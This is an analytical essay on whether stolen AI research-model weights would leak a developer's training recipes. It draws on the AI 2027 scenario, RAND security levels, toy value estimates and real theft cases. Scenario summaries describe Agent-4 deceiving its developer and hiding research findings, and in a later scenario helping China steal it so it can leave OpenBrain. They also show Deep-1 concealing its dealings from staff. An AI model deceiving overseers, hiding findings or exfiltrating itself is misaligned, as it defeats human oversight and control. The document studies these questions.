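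DeepCent first uses its copy of Agent-2 to fix problems in its own training system. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, on a mixture of chips that are hard to run together, and its training code is slow and often fails. Within a month or so, Agent-2 has helped DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. A good engineer could do this work without remembering anything about OpenBrain.

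Dean's figures for the two companies' multipliers show how long the benefit lasts:

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 88% |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

In AI 2027, the theft keeps DeepCent close to OpenBrain for a few months before OpenBrain pulls ahead. In March, OpenBrain makes two major advances, one in how models reason and one in how they learn from long attempts at a task, and uses them to build Agent-3. The copy China stole in February predates both advances.

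By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, compared with about six in mid-2026. But it works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. Two months is also a long time by then, since a multiplier of 25 means about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month.

The stolen model, Agent-2, can't account for all of DeepCent's gains, because it started with a multiplier of 3 and DeepCent reaches 10. DeepCent has trained its copy further and, until August, has a spy at OpenBrain. Before losing him, it receives the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. After that it has to train its own models.

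In both endings of *AI 2027*, the stolen copy of Agent-2 matters little a year after the theft. In the race ending, DeepCent falls three months behind by November 2027 and has its own mildly superhuman model in early 2028. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 for deceiving it and returns to a weaker design. DeepCent catches up in December 2027, but OpenBrain by then has five times as much computing power and slowly regains the lead.

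### Whether Agent-2's weights contain recipes

*AI 2027* presents Agent-2's weights as valuable because they speed up research, and never describes them as containing recipes. In the scenario, China gets recipes separately, through people and stolen code. Russia's spies also routinely steal algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no large AI project.

Some details of the story would still put recipes, or parts of them, into the weights. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-1 is good at AI research partly because OpenBrain can use its own large codebases as training data. Agent-2 then trains almost continuously on tasks that include research. It therefore fits Banerjee's exception for models that keep learning while in use, and probably his exception for models trained on internal material. In another footnote, Agent-3 picks up the company's internal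 narrative about safety, which it has "been implicitly trained to agree with".

In June 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers often propose an idea, and the AIs immediately report that they tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. A record of these failed experiments would be valuable to a thief, but it is unclear whether the AIs remember the tests or look them up. Agent-3 also has a long-term memory made of vectors, which its developer can detach from the model, and some of these memory banks serve a whole company. A thief who took only Agent-3's weights could miss everything in the memory banks.

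If Agent-2 contained OpenBrain's recipes, the first months after the theft might look much the same, because China's spies were already supplying many of the same secrets. The model might add a fuller record, with more of the failures. Recipes in the weights would matter much more after August, when China has no spy left at OpenBrain and stealing a later model could be its only way to learn the company's newer methods.

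In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own staff try to get research findings out of their model, Agent-4. They suspect that it is hiding what it has learned about the inner workings of neural networks. They isolate copies of the model from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. All the copies claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another on the details. With the help of a lie detector, the researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of how neural networks work internally.

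A thief could question isolated copies of a stolen model, as OpenBrain's staff do with Agent-4. Contradictions between the copies' answers would expose some fabrications, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the answers were true. OpenBrain's staff can also compare the new answers with Agent-4's earlier statements, which a thief with only the weights would not have.

### The security forecast

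Dean keeps weights and recipes apart in the security forecast as well. He adapts RAND's five security levels, each of which corresponds to a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping that class of attacker from stealing its frontier model within two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of leaking no more than 1 KB of the month's most important 10 KB of information, ranked by usefulness. (RAND has since defined five levels for algorithmic insights too.)

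A kilobyte is about 170 words of English. The invented note about old web text has roughly 300 characters, so three notes like it would use up the month's allowance.

Dean argues that secrets are much harder to protect than weights because they are so small. He compares 1 KB a month with 2 TB a month and puts the difference at around a million times. The real ratio is

2 TB / 1 KB = (2 × 10¹²) / 10³ = 2 × 10⁹

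or two billion. A million would be right if the secrets came to 2 MB. The slip makes his argument look weaker than it is. He adds that around 1,000 employees have fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory, which nobody could do with a weight file.

His forecast for OpenBrain is as follows:

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
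|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Employees with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the weights contain the secrets, an attacker could get the secrets by either route, so their level of protection would be the lower of the two levels. But in every column of the table, the level for secrets is already the same as the level for weights or lower. On Dean's numbers, training the model on the secrets would therefore give an attacker a second way to get them without reducing their level of protection. It would reduce the level at a developer that guarded its notes more closely than its models.

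The one-month limit also matters because a model could contain some of the last month's most important 10 KB only if its training continued into that month, as it would for a model that OpenBrain updates daily.

The figures for spies are rough. Dean starts by assuming that China has compromised 0.5% of employees with access, based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. He also polled people at AI security workshops. Of 27 who answered in November 2024, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. In a poll of about ten people in January 2025, the average estimate was a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening. The respondents know the field, but they were very few, and Dean did not ask them what the stolen weights would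 contain.

### Whether China would steal a second model

After the theft, OpenBrain limits how fast data can leave its data centres. Agent-3 is a file of about 10 TB, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies also expect to notice the preparations.

Readers questioned whether this would be enough. In an online discussion after publication, someone who had worked on the story replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the decision to leave it out had been a toss-up. The team left it out mainly because OpenBrain and the government could make another theft much slower and harder at fairly low cost, and because China was only two or three months behind and so had less to gain.

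Someone who had commented on the draft before publication now thought a second theft more likely than not. Models seemed to be getting smaller, with more of their ability coming from reinforcement learning, and a limit on outgoing data protects a small file less. He also thought the security forecast had overlooked distillation, which could transfer what a model had learned through reinforcement learning without copying its full weights, but he expected this to change the forecast only moderately.

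Both sides judge a second theft by how much of OpenBrain's lead it would remove. If research models also contain recipes, the case for stealing again is stronger. Agent-4 appears in September, a month after China loses its last spy, and by then AIs are doing most of the research. The AIs' records would hold methods that few people at OpenBrain fully understand and that no spy could have passed on.

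### Other accounts of theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027*. In its chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for China, so in his account the recipe does not come with the model. He wanted developers to protect their secrets at once, years before the weights would need the same level of security.

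Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, so a lead of t years is worth a factor of

10^(0.5·t)

That gives a factor of 10 for a two-year lead and 100 for a four-year lead. A six-month lead, like OpenBrain's in mid-2026, would give only 1.8. He expected other algorithmic gains as well, but the large factors still depend on American companies being years ahead.

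One early test went against that assumption. Aschenbrenner expected the next breakthroughs to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, and warned that China might get stuck without them. Seven months later, DeepSeek published R1, trained largely by reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo and his co-writers describe it as competitive with OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024. The true gap was well short of two years, though they think it was longer than the month between the two releases because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for some time.

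Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just as AI was about to start improving itself rapidly. He thought such a theft would be enough for China to catch up, even from far behind. The model would not need to contain any recipes, because it could develop new ones. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent steals a model close to this but still falls behind because it lacks computing power. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought that China might build larger data centres than the United States. The difference between the two accounts over how much a research model is worth therefore depends little on what its weights contain.

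In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more concerned about terrorists and small hostile states. They want governments to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from such groups, which might use them to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. This argument does not require the weights to contain recipes, because a terrorist group needs a working model and has no large cluster to train another.

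Hendrycks and colleagues expect each major power to watch its rivals' AI projects and sabotage any that threatens to give one country dominance. A stolen research model might help a country watch a rival. If the model had learned its developer's plans, the country could ask it how close the developer was to its next model. The answer would not need to be as precise as it would for someone trying to copy a learning rate.

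Research knowledge does travel with the stolen model in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the organisation behind *AI 2027*. China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, as in *AI 2027*, and DeepCent simply fine-tunes and renames it Deep-1. In October China also gets Agent-4, which wants to leave OpenBrain and helps with the theft. Agent-4 gives Deep-1 "a wealth of algorithmic insights", and Deep-1 becomes far more capable. By early November, China leads the race.

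This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a stolen model carrying its developer's recipes, but it is unclear whether Agent-4 recalls methods that OpenBrain had already developed or is a good enough researcher to produce new ones for DeepCent. Agent-4 cooperates, so nobody has to extract anything from it. DeepCent's staff worry about American trickery and leave Deep-1 to decide how far to trust Agent-4. But Deep-1 has its own aims and hides its dealings with Agent-4 from the staff, so they have no independent check on what Deep-1 has learned.

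### Events and revisions up to December 2026

The fictional theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is still two months away. There seems to be no public report of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though a successful theft might stay secret. In the real case that Aschenbrenner cites, American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing important AI code from Google in 2022 and 2023. That fits the pattern in *AI 2027*, where code and secrets leak for years before anyone steals a model.

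Kokotajlo and his co-writers have revised their timelines more than once. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. A note added that November explains that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. By late 2026, Lifland, one of the co-writers, and his colleagues were forecasting that AI researchers would overtake unaided human researchers in 2027. The milestones differ, but this is close to the story's original schedule. The notes added to *AI 2027* in 2025 concern timing and leave the account of the theft unchanged.

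Research speed is also roughly in line with the story. Dean gave OpenBrain an algorithmic progress multiplier of 2 for December 2026, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimated 1.7 for Anthropic. If that figure covers computing power as well as algorithms, the matching multiplier is 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4, a little ahead of the story, though METR's range included much lower figures.

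At least one developer, Google, has trained a model on more than the codebases mentioned in the footnote about OpenBrain. Gemini for Google also learned from many other engineering records. If a leading developer also trains its research model on records of its AI research, a theft like the one in *AI 2027* could give the thief more than the research speed that Kokotajlo and his co-writers counted.

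## How much more are such weights worth to a spy than ordinary ones?

A stolen model is useful immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone with a frontier model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research. Stolen know-how takes longer to use, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who learned the method before its inventors published it could have used it to make every language model the thief trained much more useful. To benefit, the thief would need the computing power, data and engineers to train models.

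The weights of an internal research model might give a spy both a usable model and its developer's research recipes. The model would be useful even if it contained no information about the developer's experiments, so comparing its value to a spy with that of an ordinary frontier model requires estimating how much that information adds.

Ordinary weights are already worth a lot. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's reports about AI security, estimates that weights save a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included. Running the model costs very little. Weights might also advance the thief's progress by years.

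### A rough calculation

A simple estimate of the added value is

added value = W × a × b × c × d

where W is what the whole recipe would be worth to this thief, and the other four are chances:

- a, that the recipe is in the weights
- b, that the thief can get the model to state it
- c, that the thief can recognise it as true
- d, that the thief does not already have it

Each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes having favored the thief. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the product is 0.072, so the theft adds about 7% of the recipe's value.

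W depends on the thief's training budget and how far behind the thief is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A thief whose methods are m months behind could therefore save a share of

1 − 2^(−m/8)

of the cost of a training run by catching up. That is about 41% for a thief six months behind and 88% for one two years behind. The table applies this to a state with a large cluster and spies inside the developer, and to a newcomer with neither. All the inputs are invented.

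| | Well-placed state | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the thief's next training run | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Months behind | 6 | 24 |
| Worth of the whole recipe (W) | $405 million | $17.5 million |
| In the weights (a) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Thief can get it out (b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thief can recognise it (c) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Thief does not already have it (d) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product of the four chances | 7% | 12% |
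| Added value | $29 million | $2.1 million |

For the state, d matters most of the four chances. If the state had no other source of secrets, the added value would rise from $29 million to $97 million. If it were certain to get the recipe out of the model, that would only double the $29 million. So a developer that caught the state's spies would also make its research model more attractive to steal.

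The newcomer has no secrets yet, but it can't afford many test runs, so it is less likely to recognise a true recipe. Its small budget matters more, because even if all four chances were 1, the recipe would save it only $17.5 million, less than the state can expect with much worse odds. The estimate for the newcomer is probably also too high, because many of the gains behind the eight-month figure appear only in large training runs.

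These sums cover a single run. A thief could reuse the same methods in later runs until they became public or outdated.

The formula also treats the recipe as one item, and this can make the answer too high. Suppose half of the recipe's value is in the main settings and half is in lessons from failed experiments. The developer's records mention the settings often, so the thief has a 60% chance of getting each one out of the model, but only a 10% chance that it is new, because spies have already passed most of them on. The failures are the reverse, with a 10% chance of getting each one out and a 90% chance that it is new. Multiplying the averages gives 0.35 × 0.5 = 17.5%. Working out each half separately gives

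(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 7.5%

The parts that are easiest to get out of the model may be the ones the thief needs least.

### Cheaper ways to get the same secrets

Many research secrets fit into a few sentences, so they can leak from a company by almost any route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who thought even an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived employees, and former employees. The specialists consistently ranked human sources first. Some said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

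The same report cites a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to get sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

Even a small group of trusted employees is likely to leak. Nevo imagines a company that lets 50 employees read its model's weights and is 98% sure of each one. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is

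0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Far more people know research secrets. Dean estimated that 1,000 people knew them at a leading developer at the end of 2024. With that many, the company would have to be 99.9% sure of each person to get about the same result. Both figures assume that each person decides independently of the others.

The Google case that Aschenbrenner cited has since gone to trial. The engineer, Linwei Ding, took thousands of pages about Google's AI infrastructure, covering hardware blueprints and the software the company uses to train large language models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for China's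 benefit. The espionage convictions were later overturned, but the theft convictions stand, The Next Web reports.

In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

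In a second case, which is still open, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, arrested in October 2026, of hiding a recorder in a meeting room that executives used. Officials say the device was meant to record conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in The Wall Street Journal, describes a microphone and a thumb-sized circuit board wrapped in toilet paper behind a television. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* reports that OpenAI found the device around 30 September in one of its San Francisco offices.

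The engineer has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting spoken conversations. Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*), but they have not charged him with spying for a government. He is free on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*), and his trial is set for 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

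Whatever the court decides, a microphone is a cheap way to collect research secrets. An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words, while the invented note about old web text has fewer than 60. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had already listed hidden recorders in meeting rooms among six attack routes they added specifically for insights.

Both cases support the view that a spy can get know-how without stealing a model, but in both the company noticed. Ding's documents described the machines and software for large training runs, which overlap only partly with a recipe. A recorder picks up whatever people happen to discuss. Neither method lets the thief ask questions about a subject of their choice.

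### Putting separate secrets in one file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence for insights, which means dividing secrets so that each employee can see only some of them. In their example, a researcher on the data team at their imaginary company wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. With moderate controls, she gets a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between those two teams. Under the strictest controls, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people prepare her summary in a separate building, and a security officer checks it.

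If the company trained a research model on both teams' records, the researcher could ask the model her question, and so could anyone who stole the model.

For a thief who needs secrets from every team, one file could be far easier to get. Suppose there are five compartments, with a 30% chance of breaking into each. If the chances are independent, the thief will get into all five with a probability of

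0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

A 10% chance of stealing the weights would be about 40 times the chance that all five separate break-ins succeed. On average, though, the break-ins would yield 30% of the secrets and the weights only 2.4%. The second figure multiplies the 10% chance of theft by the earlier chances that the secrets are in the model (0.8), can be extracted (0.5) and are recognisable (0.6). The model is the better target only if the thief needs pieces from all the teams together or can't carry out five operations.

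The thief can also question a stolen model for months without anyone noticing. An employee who keeps asking other teams for material may set off an alert, and a spy's contact inside the company can answer only a few questions before the risk becomes too high. A stolen document covers only what its writer thought to include, but the thief can ask the model about problems that come up later, such as a failure in the thief's own training run.

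Tracing the leak would also be harder. If a model repeats details that the developer altered to identify leakers, that may show only that the altered document was in its training data.

The model may also connect findings that no employee has seen together. The researcher's question is an example, since its answer depends on both the recipe and the data. At a company with strict compartments, a model trained on everything might be the only place where the two are combined. But the evidence that models can draw such conclusions from their training data mostly involves simple facts, and a wrong answer would be hard to catch because no document contains the right one.

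How much the theft adds therefore depends on whether the developer treats its model as strictly as its staff. The next table, again using invented values, changes a and d and keeps b at 0.5 and c at 0.6.

| Developer's practice | In the weights (a) | Thief does not already have it (d) | Share of the recipe's worth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff share secrets freely, and the model trains on them | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% |
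| Staff work in compartments, but one model trains on everything | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Staff work in compartments, and the most sensitive notes stay out of training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3% |

The added value is large only at the second developer, which guards its secrets carefully but puts them all in one file. At the first, a spy can get the secrets more easily from people, and at the third, the model contains few of them. A company could easily end up like the second if its security team wrote the rules for people and its researchers chose the training data.

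### Separate security levels for weights and insights

RAND's five security levels for insights use the same classes of attacker as its five levels for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
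| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

(Insiders usually have much less money than the third row suggests, but they already have access.)

From level 2 up, a developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. That restriction would be impractical for insights. The developer may choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

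A model trained on the insights blurs this division. The rules for weights mainly aim to stop anyone from copying the file, while many of the rules for insights limit how much any one person can learn. Even if a developer prevented all copying of such a model, every employee who used it could still learn secrets from every compartment.

Several of the measures for insights would be hard to reconcile with training such a model. At level 3, software monitors for people repeatedly copying material from several compartments into one place, as an engineer would to assemble the training data. Sensitive components should also be combined only while a particular job needs them, whereas a trained model combines them permanently. At level 4, temporary copies of insights expire, but a model trained on one would keep what it had learned. The operating system also labels any file derived from a sensitive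 one and restricts where it can go. If a developer applied this rule to weights, the model would inherit the restrictions on every document in its training data, and very few people could use it.

Starting at level 2, the rule is that a model trained on insights should stay within the same security boundary. This would cover an internal research model, but the rule is mostly about outputs and includes nothing about moving the weight file to a higher security level. At a company with many compartments, "the same boundary" might mean a separate model for each compartment, which would remove much of the benefit of training on all the records.

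Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not intend these levels as a requirement for companies. They also suggest unalterable logs for sensitive documents, citing guidance on AI training data that security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2025. A developer that kept such a log of its training data could at least see which secrets a stolen model might contain.

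### Who would pay more for the recipe

A rival laboratory has the most to gain from the recipe relative to the model. Its own models are nearly as good, and it could hardly sell a stolen one openly. If it were three months behind and about to spend $1 billion on a training run, the whole recipe would save it about 23%, or $229 million, by the earlier formula. It also has the staff to judge the model's answers and the computers to test them. But it can learn a good deal by hiring the developer's former employees, with less legal risk. Ding's case shows the legal risk of theft. Prosecutors could not prove a link to a foreign government, but the theft charges did not require one. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took the documents to build a startup in China, so the intended user was a company.

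A state with little computing power would mainly want the model. Parts of the recipe could still help it, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training and inference methods often take little computing power to apply, even to models anyone can download. It could also pass the rest of the recipe to an ally with more computing power.

Good methods can make up for some missing hardware, but perhaps less than the best-known example, DeepSeek, suggests. The Chinese company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A state with a few hundred processors would have far less hardware than that.

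A criminal group would want a model it could run, for fraud or for breaking into computers, or a file it could hold to ransom. Its only use for a pretraining recipe would be to sell it, which is hard because a buyer has to see the recipe and then pay for training runs to check it. Criminals and governments do buy undisclosed software flaws, at prices that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but a buyer can check quite quickly whether a flaw works. The group would probably do better to sell the whole weight file, which a buyer can test in an afternoon. It might get a higher price by showing that the model can reproduce the developer's internal names and code, although that would not prove that the model can reproduce a recipe.
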